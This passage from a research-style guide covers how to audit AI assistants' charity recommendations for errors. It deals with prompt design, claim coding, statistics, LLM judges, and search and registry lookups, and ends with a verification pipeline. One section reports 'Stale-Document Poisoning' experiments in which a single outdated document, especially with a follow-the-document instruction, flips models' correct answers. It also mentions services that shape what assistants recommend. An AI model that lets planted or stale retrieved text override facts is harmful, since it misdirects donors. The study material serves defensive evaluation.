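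To test the automated judge, eight people coded 300 responses, with two people coding each one. The team used 100 of these responses to improve its coding guide and kept the other 200 for a single final test. The judge agreed with the human coders about as well as they agreed with each other on whether a response advised against a treatment.

A charity audit needs an answer key, at least for the facts. Flathers and colleagues deliberately did without one because experts disagree about treatment, but Ibrahim and Zaki show how to get one from official records. They extracted every recommended name and looked for it in a federal register under the right city and state. When their proprietary model could not search, only 11% of the doctors it named matched a clinician in the city, compared with 64% when it could. An error rate therefore means little unless the team also reports whether search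 was on.

### Writing the prompts

A reasonable plan has 200 prompts, 40 of each type in this table.

| Type | Example | How to choose the prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | "I have $100 to give. Where should it go?" | Vary the amount and the wording |
| Local | "Which food charities near Toledo could use a donation?" | Draw towns at random, including small ones |
| Specialist cause | "Who helps children who stammer?" | Draw causes at random from a register's categories |
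| Fresh disaster | "Who is helping after this week's flood in ...?" | Fill in the place within days of the event |
| Outside the United States | "Which charities train midwives in Kenya?" | Choose countries with searchable registers, and ask some questions in the local language |

A question's wording affects how often an assistant answers. Ibrahim and Zaki tested an open-weight model, which anyone can download. It never refused to list a few well-regarded options, but it refused 64% to 84% of the time when they asked which doctor or nursing home it would trust most or pick for a family member. Each type of question should therefore include several wordings in equal numbers.

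Prompts should usually leave the number of charities open. When asked about one kind of treatment, such as medical procedures, models in the mental health audit recommended many more options that they themselves rated as poor first choices. These options made up 136 of the 777 common recommendations, compared with 8 of 239 when the question was open. Asking for five charities could encourage padding in the same way. Some donors do ask for a fixed number, though, so perhaps a quarter of the prompts should too. A few of those prompts should have only one match in the register, so that the right answer is to name only that charity.

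All these prompts let the assistant choose the charities. As the voting comparison suggested, an assistant may do much worse when the donor names the charity. The team can test this with another 100 prompts, half asking about a charity that has closed or merged and half about one that still operates. These are quick to mark because the team already knows the answers. They need a separate error rate because the team chose how many closed charities to include.

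### Running them

The team should fix the prompts and coding rules before seeing any answers. It then sends each prompt in a new conversation, three times with search on and three times with search off, and saves:

- the full answer and its links
- the model's name and version, and any settings
- the date and time
- the account's country and any location that the assistant received
- whether search was on, and whether the assistant actually searched
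- the register entries and evaluator pages for every charity named, from the same day

Without register records from the day of the test, evaluators could wrongly count a charity that closed in the following week as an error. Where a register offers a bulk download, they can check most of the names against one file.

The exact version of a model can be hard to identify. Only five of the 41 models in *Curbside Chatbots* offered a dated version that would stay the same, so for the others the team recorded whatever name the developer's system returned. The user's location can also be hard to set. In *Invisible to the Machine*, an audit of restaurant recommendations in Bali, Pitenin (2026) found no way to give Gemini's programming interface a user location and named the place in every question instead.

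The test should use the model's default temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, because that is what donors get. Lowering the temperature can make results steadier, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against doing so for this purpose because it changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score.

Most teams will send prompts through an AI developer's API, which is faster than typing into the app but may give different answers. Consumer apps add hidden instructions, safety filters, memory and often search, as Flathers and colleagues acknowledge. An auditor's settings can also affect the answers. Pitenin capped Claude at two searches per question to save money, and Claude used both in 97.6% of runs, so it might well have searched more without the cap.

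*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends testing how closely such a copy matches the real chatbot. A team could type 40 of its prompts into the app on the same day it runs them through the interface, using a new account with memory off, and compare the charities named. The two lists will differ even if the interface is a perfect copy, because an assistant's answers vary from run to run. When Pitenin repeated a question to the same assistant, only 22% to 45% of all the venues named in either answer appeared in both, depending on the assistant. The team could therefore also run the prompts through the interface a second time and measure how much the two interface lists overlap. If the app's list overlaps with the interface's much less than that, the results describe the interface and may not hold for the app.

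### From an answer to coded claims

Recommending a charity implies that it exists, is open and can lawfully receive gifts. Coders should check those three claims for every charity, even if the answer doesn't state them. Otherwise, an assistant that only lists names will seem more accurate than one that explains its choices. Coders should also check every other factual claim in the answer.

Suppose an answer reads: "Ashgill Meals (EIN 00-7654321), rated four stars by Charity Navigator, delivers 300 hot lunches a day in Toledo and is one of the best ways to help older people." The charity and the findings in the table are invented for this example.

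| Claim | Evidence | Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It exists | Register entry | Correct |
| It is open | Recent return and a current website | Correct |
| It can receive gifts | Register status | Correct |
| Its EIN is 00-7654321 | Register entry | Wrong, since the number belongs to nobody |
| It has four stars | Saved rating page | Outdated, since it has had three since June |
| It delivers lunches in Toledo | The charity's website | Correct |
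| It delivers 300 a day | No published figure, and no reply from the charity | Unresolved |
| It is one of the best ways to help | None | Not coded, because it is an opinion |

The coders should give outdated answers their own code, separate from guesses, because the two have different causes and remedies. They should also mark any error that could change who gets the money or whether the donor gets tax relief.

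Two people should code each charity separately, without knowing which model named it or whether search was on, and a third can settle disagreements. Percentage agreement is a poor check on the coders' work. If 96% of claims are correct, two coders who mark everything correct without looking will agree every time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In *Curbside Chatbots*, human coders agreed on 77% of responses about whether the model had advised seeing a professional, but alpha was only 0.39 because most responses gave that advice. The team had set a minimum alpha of 0.80 for using its main coding guide unchanged and 0.67 for using it after revisions, which are sensible thresholds here too.

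The rule for unresolved names matters more than it might seem. In Pitenin's audit, 2,452 of 12,439 mentions at first matched no venue in Bali. Web searches showed that 941 of them were other names for real venues and 93 were for places that had closed for good. Only one name, mentioned ten times, looked invented, which gives a fabrication rate of 0.08%. But about 1,340 mentions were never settled. Counting them all as inventions would raise the rate to about 11%. Most were probably real places under slightly different names, so the low figure is likely to be nearer the truth, though it is also the lowest that the evidence allows. (Pitenin's company sells tools for tracking how AI systems present businesses, an interest the paper discloses.)

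A sensible rule is to call a charity nonexistent only after both coders have searched the register, the web and local news, tried shorter versions of the name, and looked for a parent body or fiscal sponsor. If they find a trace they can't confirm, they mark the name unresolved. The team then publishes two rates, one that counts unresolved names as real and one that counts them as nonexistent.

A recommended name can also match a real charity by chance. Of the doctors named by Ibrahim and Zaki's open-weight model, 80% existed somewhere in the United States, but shuffling the first and last names at random still produced real doctors' names 69% of the time. Charity names made of common words will have the same problem. The team can measure it by looking up each recommended name in a randomly chosen wrong town. If 5% of the names match there, a similar share of the matches in the right town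 could be due to chance.

### One set of answers, four error rates

Suppose 100 answers recommend five charities each and make four checkable claims about each one. The coders find 40 wrong claims.

| Unit | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | 40 | 2,000 | 2% |
| Recommendation | 30 | 500 | 6% |
| Different charity | 24 | 200 | 12% |
| Answer with at least one error | 20 | 100 | 20% |

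All four rates are correct. The third is higher than the second because it counts each charity only once, and the assistant repeatedly names a few famous charities and gets them right. In Ibrahim and Zaki's study, counting each financial advisory firm once lowered the share of the proprietary model's matched recommendations that were for firms with a misconduct record from 18.3% to 9.0% when the model had no search.

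The error rate per recommendation is probably the best headline figure, because it is the chance that a donor who picks one charity at random from an answer will pick one with an error, which is 6% here. The error rate per claim is better for finding out what goes wrong. The error rate per answer depends heavily on the answer's length, so it is suitable only for comparing assistants that name similar numbers of charities.

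The average across all 200 prompts can also be misleading, because it weights the five types of request equally even though donors make some types more often than others. Unless the team knows how often donors make each type, it should report a separate error rate for each.

### Refusals and omissions

An assistant that recommends no charities makes no errors about them, so it would get the best possible error rate. The team should therefore also count how many requests produced at least one sound recommendation, meaning a charity that exists, is open, fits the request and is described without errors. In this invented comparison, assistant B has the lower error rate but is much less useful.

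| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 100 | 100 |
| Answers that name a charity | 100 | 20 |
| Charities named | 500 | 40 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 0 |
| Error rate | 4% | 0% |
| Requests with a sound recommendation | 99 | 20 |

Assistant B may not be more accurate, since a true error rate of 7% could still produce no errors in 40 recommendations. The team should also count flat refusals separately from answers that send the donor to a charity register or evaluator, which at least give her somewhere to look.

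Coders should record a serious omission when an answer leaves out a fact that would probably change the donor's decision, for example if the saved evaluator page carries a fraud alert and the answer gives only the star rating. They should report serious omissions beside the error rate. Leaving out a suitable charity isn't an error, because an answer doesn't need to list every one.

### How many recommendations are enough

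Suppose the team checks 300 recommendations and finds no nonexistent charity. The usual formula for error bars then gives a range from 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses this failure to argue against the formula for small tests. A better guide is the "rule of three", which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives for medical trials. If none of *n* independent recommendations names a nonexistent charity, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 recommendations. If the true rate were 1%, the team would still find none about one time in 20.

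When a sample contains errors, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, among other methods. For 12 errors in 300 recommendations, the interval runs from 2.3% to 6.9%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that can calculate it and most of the other statistics in this section.

Comparing two conditions takes more data. Suppose the true error rates are 4% without search and 1% with it. *Statistical primer* gives a formula for the number of recommendations needed in each condition:

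n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average, 2.5%. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it would detect the difference four times in five. The result is

n = (0.4328 + 0.1850)² / 0.03² ≈ 424

Smaller differences need far more. Telling 2% from 1% takes about 2,300 recommendations per condition.

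These figures assume that the recommendations are independent, but five charities in one answer usually aren't. If the assistant relied on a single old web page, several of them may be out of date at once. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of charities per answer and ρ is the correlation between them. With five charities and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2.

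| Correlation within an answer | Design effect | Recommendations per condition | Answers per condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 424 | 85 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 594 | 119 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 763 | 153 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 933 | 187 |

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for charity advice. Most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, according to the same article, so 0.3 is a cautious guess. A pilot can replace that guess with an estimate. For example, if the pilot's design effect is 1.6, the correlation is (1.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.15.

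The correction also weakens the earlier result of no errors in 300 recommendations. If those recommendations came from 60 answers, they carry about as much information as 136 independent ones (300/2.2), and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to 2.2%. The team would need about 660 recommendations with no errors to bring the limit back to 1%.

Repeating a prompt adds less information than writing a new one. With 200 prompts and five charities per answer, a single run gives 1,000 recommendations per condition, worth about 455 independent ones. Three runs give 3,000, but if all 15 recommendations from a prompt share the 0.3 correlation, they are worth only about 577. Running 600 different prompts once would also give 3,000, worth about 1,364. Three runs still help to separate guesses from outdated information, because only the guesses tend to change between runs. The extra runs also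 take little work to check when the same charities reappear.

The plan therefore has enough prompts to distinguish a 4% error rate from a 1% one when comparing search on with search off, provided answers average about five charities. It has too few to compare local requests with general ones. That would take 147 prompts of each type on the same assumptions, so a team that cares mostly about local charities should make most of its prompts local requests.

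Using the same prompts in both conditions helps because the team can compare results prompt by prompt. By Miller's formula, this halves the variance of the difference between the two sets of scores if they vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5. The gain may be smaller for rare errors. Whatever the design, the error bars should come from resampling whole prompts, with all their answers, rather than single recommendations.

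### Letting a model do the checking

Automated checking requires matching names to a register and judging claims, and mistakes in either can badly distort the error rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) tested ways of matching recommended toys to a catalogue of about 890,000 products. In a hand-checked sample, a person found 48.9% of the recommendations in the catalogue, while a popular matching rule found 93.8%. The rule accepts any entry whose words all appear in the recommended title, so if a charity register had an entry called "Hope", the rule would count an invented charity such as the Hope Fund for Harrowmere Children as real.

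Ravikumar got much closer with a language model that was given eight possible matches and chose one or none. In an early version of the test, the human checker saw only the candidates that the matcher had found, so nobody could notice the ones it had missed. A charity team could easily make the same mistake. Coders need to search the register themselves, without first seeing the judge's verdict.

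A judge that looks accurate can still be useless. If 96% of claims are right, a judge that approves everything is 96% accurate and finds no errors. The team therefore needs two figures from claims that people have checked: the share of wrong claims that the judge flags (q₁) and the share of right claims that it passes (q₀). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard correction, in which p is the share of all claims that the judge flags:

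error rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 6% of claims, catches 80% of the wrong ones and passes 97% of the right ones. The corrected error rate is (0.06 − 0.03)/(0.80 − 0.03) = 3.9%. But if the 97% comes from 300 hand-checked claims, the true figure could be from about 95% to 99%, and the corrected rate from about 1.5% to 6%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that running the judge on more claims doesn't remove this uncertainty. With very few labels, the correction can even produce negative error rates. Ravikumar had only three confirmed errors for one catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

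For a small team, the judge is more useful for choosing which claims people should check. Suppose it flags 180 of 3,000 claims, and the coders confirm that 94 of those are wrong. They also check 300 of the 2,820 claims that it passed and find three errors, which suggests about 28 among all the passed claims. After checking 480 claims instead of 3,000, the coders can estimate an error rate of (94 + 28)/3,000, or 4.1%, with a range of roughly 3.5% to 5.9% before allowing for clustering.

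A team testing several assistants should hand-check a sample of the claims the judge passed from each one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that one hand-checked set can serve for every model only if the judge is equally reliable on all of them. It may not be if it is lenient towards answers like its own. Flathers and colleagues used a judge that was also one of the 41 models under test. A charity team can avoid this overlap by choosing a judge from a developer whose assistants it isn't testing.

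## Connecting an assistant to search, registers and evaluator data

Web search makes AI assistants considerably more accurate, but it can replace a right answer with an outdated one. Looking up a charity by its registration number keeps invented numbers out of the answer, but the record may belong to a different charity from the one the donor means. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on medicine, law, research and general facts. None of these experiments tested charities, so they indicate which errors a builder should expect, but not how common those errors are in donation advice.

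Somebody building an assistant for donors can choose among four setups, or combine them.

| Setup | Errors it removes | Errors it leaves | Errors it adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory only | None | All of them | None |
| Open web search | Many invented names and numbers, and some outdated facts | Closures that few pages report, and mixed-up names | Claims from old pages and poor lists, and citations that don't support the claim |
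| Search limited to trusted sites | Most claims from poor lists and fake sites | Old pages on the trusted sites, and misread pages | Omission of charities that the sites don't cover |
| Direct lookup by number | Numbers that belong to nobody, and most false claims about legal status | Ended programmes and recent closures | Official records for the wrong charity, and rejection of real groups that have no number |

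### Memory only

Without search or a database, an assistant has to produce registration numbers from memory. Medical coding poses a similar problem, because each medical term has a long, arbitrary standard number. According to *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), 18% to 54% of the codes that models gave without retrieval were invalid. Routine blood tests were among the terms most likely to get an invented code, so a model may not recall a number even when the name is familiar.

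In most setups, more than 99% of the invalid codes had a wrong check digit, so a short program could have rejected them without a database. Checking the digit would also work for Australian charity numbers but not for American EINs.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others invented. The models tended to guess about the obscure items but were more likely to abstain on the invented ones. The researchers suspect that obscure items leave just enough traces in training text to prompt a guess. An assistant may therefore tell a donor that it doesn't know a fictional charity, but guess about a real village hospice. The test didn't cover requests for a list, where the model supplies the names itself.

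### Open web search

In 2024, Furumai and colleagues described PersuaBot, a chatbot that grounded its donation appeals in retrieved facts. It was designed to persuade people to give, not to help them choose a charity. Accuracy in donation appeals may matter more now, since *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that language models outperform humans at writing them.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025; since updated with experiments from August 2026) has the clearest comparison of the same models with and without search. Kale asked four models 783 factual questions that they could in principle answer from their training. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 41.4% right without search and 74.7% with it. GPT-5-mini improved from 52.3% to 84.6%.

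Haiku chose to search on 681 of the questions, with these results:

| | Right after searching | Wrong after searching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right without search | 210 | 33 |
| Wrong without search | 295 | 143 |

Search fixed about nine answers for every one it spoiled, which is a very good trade. It also left 143 answers wrong, and users may have trusted those more, because all four models became overconfident when they had search. The average gap between Haiku's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 14 to 26 percentage points. (The two larger models also improved with search, but the paper's figures for them conflict. GPT-5's overall score without search implies about 192 wrong answers, while another table counts 418.)

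Kale's other test is closer to asking whether a charity is still open. It has 288 questions about facts that changed after the models' training, such as who currently runs a company. With search on, the four models got only 61% to 71% right. They skipped the search on 6% to 13% of the questions and got every one of those wrong.

When a model searched and still failed, the cause was usually a badly worded query or an outdated, poor or incomplete source. Each accounted for roughly 40% to 50% of the failures Kale examined. Models rarely misread a good source. This suggests that a builder can gain more by controlling what the assistant searches for, and where, than by changing how it writes the answer.

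Kale also tested a setup that searched for every question instead of letting the model decide whether to search. A program ran one Google search, had the model summarise the top two results, and gave it the summary to answer from. Accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%. The two setups also used different search systems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who controls the search. Searching every time does at least prevent the errors that occur because a model doesn't search.

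### Old pages and poor lists

One outdated page can make a model abandon a correct answer. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 facts that had changed, such as withdrawn medical advice and overruled legal doctrines. When they added one document supporting the old answer to questions that a model had answered correctly without help, a Llama model got 30% of them wrong and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt also instructed the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

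These samples were fairly small, at about 50 questions per model, and neither model is new. But in a stress test of the newer GPT-5.5, adding one outdated document made the model change 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right.

A builder who wants to stop a charity assistant from inventing charities is likely to instruct it to rely on search results, but that instruction probably also makes it more likely to repeat information from an old page about a shelter that has closed.

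Showing a model dates doesn't reliably stop it from using outdated evidence. Ahmed and colleagues asked about each of 50 changed facts twice, supplying the same old document but changing the question's date so that the document was valid the first time and outdated the second. The models mostly failed to adjust their answers. When the prompt gave the date the old evidence stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model switched in 47 cases when a sentence gave the end date and in all 50 when a small table did. Smaller models improved less.

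A charity assistant's software should work out whether a rating or registration has expired and state the result in the prompt. A line such as "Animal Charity Evaluators recommended this charity in November 2024, and the recommendation expired in November 2026" should work much better than an old announcement with its date at the top.

Putting newer pages first helps a little. In the same study, a ranking method that used dates reduced these errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. Wrong dates could push the older page to the top, which is a risk with directories that put a new date on an old charity profile. *HoH* (2025), another study of outdated information, found that search methods returned outdated documents more than half the time.

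A ranking of the "best charities" can be recent and still worthless. *SealQA* (2025) tested models on questions for which web results conflict or are irrelevant, and found that even leading models with search were vulnerable to bad results. Letting them compute for longer often didn't help. Charities also have a growing incentive to influence what assistants find. According to The NonProfit Times' *Moore, Bonterra Unveil AI-Driven Fundraising Tools* (2026), the company Moore now sells a service meant to improve how AI platforms describe and recommend nonprofits. Such a service could correct outdated facts, but it could also promote a charity that is merely better at marketing.

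### Citations that don't support the claim

Search makes it much more likely that a cited source exists. It does less to ensure that the source supports the claim. In the main part of HalluHard, Fan and colleagues had models answer difficult questions with citations, and an automated judge opened the sources to check them. These are the failure rates for questions about research:

| Model | Search | Source missing or wrongly cited | Source doesn't support the claim |
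| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Off | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | On | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 7.0% | 29.5% |

The rates are high partly because the researchers chose hard questions and partly because the models often couldn't open the PDFs that contained the details. Most charity websites are easier to read than research papers, but annual reports and tax returns are often PDFs too, and they may be the only source for a programme's size or cost.

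*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined only whether cited web addresses worked. Depending on the model, 3% to 13% of the addresses had probably never existed, because they were dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. The researchers then gave three models a link-checking tool to correct their own citations, and the share of dead links fell from 5–16% to under 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did worse because it kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, so having software delete dead links automatically is safer.

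The archive test could also help diagnose errors about charities. If a recommended charity's website is dead but has archived copies, the charity probably closed or moved. If there are no copies, the assistant may have made up the address, although the archive doesn't cover every small charity.

A working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the leading models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The AI model that judged the claims marked them as unsupported when it was unsure, so the true support rates may be somewhat higher.

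More searching made the citations worse. As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect the models mixed up facts from the many pages they read. For charity advice, a few targeted lookups are probably better than extensive web searching.

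### Search limited to trusted sites

A builder can restrict searches to registers, evaluators and charities' own websites. This should remove most poor charity rankings and most fake donation sites. Fake sites are rare in search results anyway, although one is enough to defraud a donor. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) counted 439 malicious domains among 125,555 that search engines returned, and most AI search engines did no worse than Bing.

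A restriction to trusted sites has to be built into the search tool. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. Its web-search prompt listed trusted sites and asked the model to prefer them, but nothing prevented the model from using others.

Trusted sites keep old pages. An assistant limited to GiveWell's website could still find old praise for No Lean Season and recommend the programme, which has ended. A list of trusted sources should therefore name specific pages, such as GiveWell's current list of recommended charities, and not just whole websites.

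Models can also misreport good documents. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three AI tools on questions about supplied documents, and 12 of the 40 answers contained a hallucination. Google's NotebookLM, which cites passages from the documents, hallucinated in 2 of 15 answers, ChatGPT in 6 of 15 and Gemini in 4 of 10. These samples are too small to rank the tools.

The main new error is omission. If the trusted sites don't cover an informal group or a small overseas charity, the assistant can't recommend it.

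### Direct lookup by number

Software that accepts a charity number only if it appears in a register can't give a donor a nonexistent number. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) proves the equivalent for a system that assigns medical codes. The system rejects any code that isn't in the official codebook, so it can never output a nonexistent one. The proof doesn't cover real codes assigned to the wrong patient.

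An assistant can attach a real registration number to the wrong charity. Suppose a donor asks about the Quillmoor Trust, an invented literacy charity, and the assistant supplies the number of the Quillmoor Foundation, a hospice. A lookup would return an active status and a recent tax return, so an official source would appear to support the wrong advice.

Academic references have the same weakness. Many papers have a DOI, a permanent identifier much like a registration number. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that check references, explains that a tool that looks up only the DOI will accept a real DOI attached to the wrong title. A charity lookup should likewise check the rest of the record as well as the number.

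Matching names to records is hard. *From raw affiliations to organization identifiers* (2025) describes a system that does this for universities and companies. If several organizations share a name, it uses the city and country to choose between them. Without a location, it can return the only active organization with that name. If the organization it finds is inactive, it looks for a successor.

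The successor rule would help with merged charities such as Breast Cancer Care, provided the register records the merger. Applying the rule about active organizations to charities would be dangerous. If the Hope House a donor remembers has closed and another Hope House is still running elsewhere, the system could substitute the other one without telling the donor.

Language models can help with difficult matches. In *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a model that decided whether two records described the same person or organization reached an F1 score of 98.2%. (F1 combines the share of true matches found with the share of reported matches that are correct.) However, the model was prompted to treat two records as the same unless they conflicted. Two records with few details and no town, both for charities called Hope House, would therefore match even if the charities were different. Charity software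 should require another detail to match besides the name, such as the town or website.

### What the existing tools return

Anthropic introduced Claude's connectors to Candid, Benevity and Blackbaud when it launched Claude for Nonprofits, timed to the annual giving day GivingTuesday in December 2025. The Blackbaud connector is mainly for fundraisers. Donors can use the other two to look for charities.

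Anthropic lists six tools in the Candid connector:

| Tool | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| search_organizations | Finds nonprofits by name, EIN, place or type of work |
| identify_mentioned_organizations | Links names in Claude's answer to Candid profiles |
| knowledge_resources | Searches Candid's research, training material and news |
| taxonomy_terms | Finds Candid's categories for a cause |
| identify_locations | Turns place names into codes for searching |
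| current_date | Supplies today's date |

Anthropic's user guide doesn't mention a field for legal status or the date of a record, and the current_date tool can't show how old a profile is. Part of the connector's data comes from IRS filings, which are usually delayed, although Gleave describes its sources as "updated in real time".

If Claude recommends an invented charity whose name closely resembles a real one, the tool that links names to profiles might attach the real charity's profile and make the recommendation look verified. The guide doesn't explain how the tool chooses between similar names.

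Benevity sells software for workplace giving, and its connector for Claude covers more than 2.4 million nonprofits. According to Benevity, a search returns up to ten of them, and a second tool fetches details such as programmes, a website link and a "verification status". The documentation doesn't define that status or list registration numbers among the results. For tax information, Benevity sends users to the charity's website, Charity Navigator or GuideStar. It says the connector uses stored copies of its data that are refreshed "regularly" but doesn't say how often. Donors can't pay inside Claude, so they follow the link and give on the charity's site.

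Charity Navigator launched Horizon AI Search in November 2025. A donor can type a request such as "nonprofits in St. Louis that support youth education", and a search engine from Giving Compass matches both the words and their meaning. Charity Navigator (2025) doesn't mention legal status or record dates in the launch announcement, although its rating pages show the year of the financial data.

BBB Wise Giving Alliance gives contradictory descriptions of its chatbot, AskGive. Its *AskGive* page says the chatbot will help donors "find your perfect charity match" and give charities' accreditation status, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* says the chatbot isn't meant to suggest which charity to support. The latter page also warns that AskGive will make mistakes, may generate information "by accident", and doesn't contain everything in the group's charity reports. AskGive runs on Anthropic's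 Claude models, so it could misreport the group's material even when limited to it.

| Tool | Legal status in the documentation? | Record date in the documentation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candid connector | No | No |
| Benevity connector | No, only an undefined "verification status" | No |
| Horizon AI Search | No | No |
| AskGive | No, only BBB accreditation | No |

These tools may return more than their documentation describes. A builder can check by looking up a few charities with known problems, such as one on the IRS revocation list, one that has merged and one that closed last year. Until a tool correctly shows these problems, the builder should take legal status directly from the register.

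A connector's introduction can also be misleading. Chariot, which processes donations for nonprofits, introduces its connector as a way to look up EINs and IRS status. But the tools it then lists are for nonprofit staff to manage their organization's donations, deposits and mail, and they require a paid plan.

### The Giving Compass experiment

One randomised experiment has tested an AI charity search tool on real donors. In autumn 2024, Giving Compass recruited 291 Americans and gave each of them $50 for a nonprofit they had never supported. Some used its AI search platform, and the others used Google or any other method they chose. *Using AI to Redirect Donor Support to Smaller Organizations* (Alegria and Barnett, 2026) reports that the platform's users gave more often to local charities, chose charities with smaller assets and ended with more trust in the sector.

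Alegria reports in *The Search Algorithm Decides Which Nonprofits Survive* that platform users were 79% more likely than the comparison group to give within their own city and more than twice as likely to choose a vetted nonprofit. The two groups gave almost the same amounts.

The experiment measured which charities donors chose, but not whether the platform's descriptions were accurate, whether the charities were still operating or whether either group ran into more errors, so it can't show that a database makes advice more accurate. Alegria, Giving Compass's head of research, attributes the results to "changing what donors could see". But the platform also showed prompts encouraging donors to consider local organizations, which could explain much of the difference.

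If AI search leads donors towards small local charities, it is recommending the charities that appear least in models' training data. A tool that does this needs better accuracy checks than one that mostly recommends well-known charities such as the Red Cross.

### A pipeline that can decline

In a safer design, the language model suggests charities and writes the final answer, and ordinary software checks the charities in between. The software runs every check on every charity, because models sometimes skip a necessary search.

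1. **Resolve the name.** Search the register for the name and town, and compare the entry with the suggested charity's work and website. Stop if no entry fits or if more than one does.
2. **Fetch the number.** Copy it from the matching entry and discard any number that the model supplied.
3. **Check the status.** Read the registration or tax status and the date of the last return. Stop if the status has lapsed or the last return is more than two years old.
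4. **Fetch the dated rating.** Take the current verdict and any alert from the evaluator, along with the date. If there is no current rating, leave it out and keep the charity.
5. **Check and show the sources.** Compare the remaining claims with the charity's current pages, and delete any that the pages don't support. Stop if the pages show that the charity has closed or is a different organization. Show the donor the source and date for everything else.

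When the software stops, the assistant should decline to recommend the charity and explain which step failed. It should do the same if the register is temporarily unavailable, because relying on the model's memory would bypass the check.

Suppose an assistant working from memory makes 100 recommendations, of which 60 are correct and 40 have one error each. These numbers are invented.

| After this step | Nonexistent | Misidentified | Wrong number | Defunct | Lapsed status | Ended programme | Stale rating | Total wrong | Recommendations left |
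| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 5 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 40 | 100 |
| 1. Resolve the name | 0 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 33 | 88 |
| 2. Fetch the number | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 23 | 88 |
| 3. Check the status | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 17 | 81 |
| 4. Fetch the rating | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 81 |
| 5. Check the sources | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 79 |

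Step 1 finds no entry for four of the five nonexistent charities, but the software matches the fifth to a real charity with a similar name. It stops four of the six misidentified charities because the town or the work doesn't fit, but it also matches one correct recommendation to the wrong entry. That leaves four misidentified charities, two from the original six and two created by the software's wrong matches. Step 1 also removes four genuine groups because they use trading names or depend on another body's registration.

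Step 2 replaces all ten wrong numbers. Step 3 removes the three charities with lapsed status and three of the five defunct ones, but misses the other two because they closed so recently that their entries still look normal. It also rejects a working charity that files its returns very late. Step 4 replaces or removes the six stale ratings. In step 5, the software uses the charities' own websites to find one more closure and one more misidentification, and deletes three of the five ended programmes from the descriptions. It misses the other two because they still have pages online.

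The error rate falls from 40% to 7.6% (6 of 79), but five good recommendations out of the original 60 are lost. A builder could avoid some of those losses by having a person check unmatched groups for a trading name or a fiscal sponsor.

Half of the remaining errors are misidentified charities, the kind most likely to send money to the wrong place, so careful name matching deserves more effort than any other step. If step 1 accepted any entry with the right name, the four misidentified charities it stopped could all get through the later steps, raising the final count from 6 errors to 10. A real assistant would have different counts, so its builder should have people code a sample of recommendations after each step to see where errors get through.

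This pipeline would exclude most unregistered groups. AMINA, the donation assistant that Mokhberi and colleagues designed for immigrant charities, recommends both registered and informal groups. It shows donors each group's mission, history and current campaigns, and lets them leave public reviews. A builder who wants to include unregistered groups could list them separately, label them as having no register entry, and name a person or institution who can vouch for each one.

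## How a wrong recommendation leads to misdirected or stolen money

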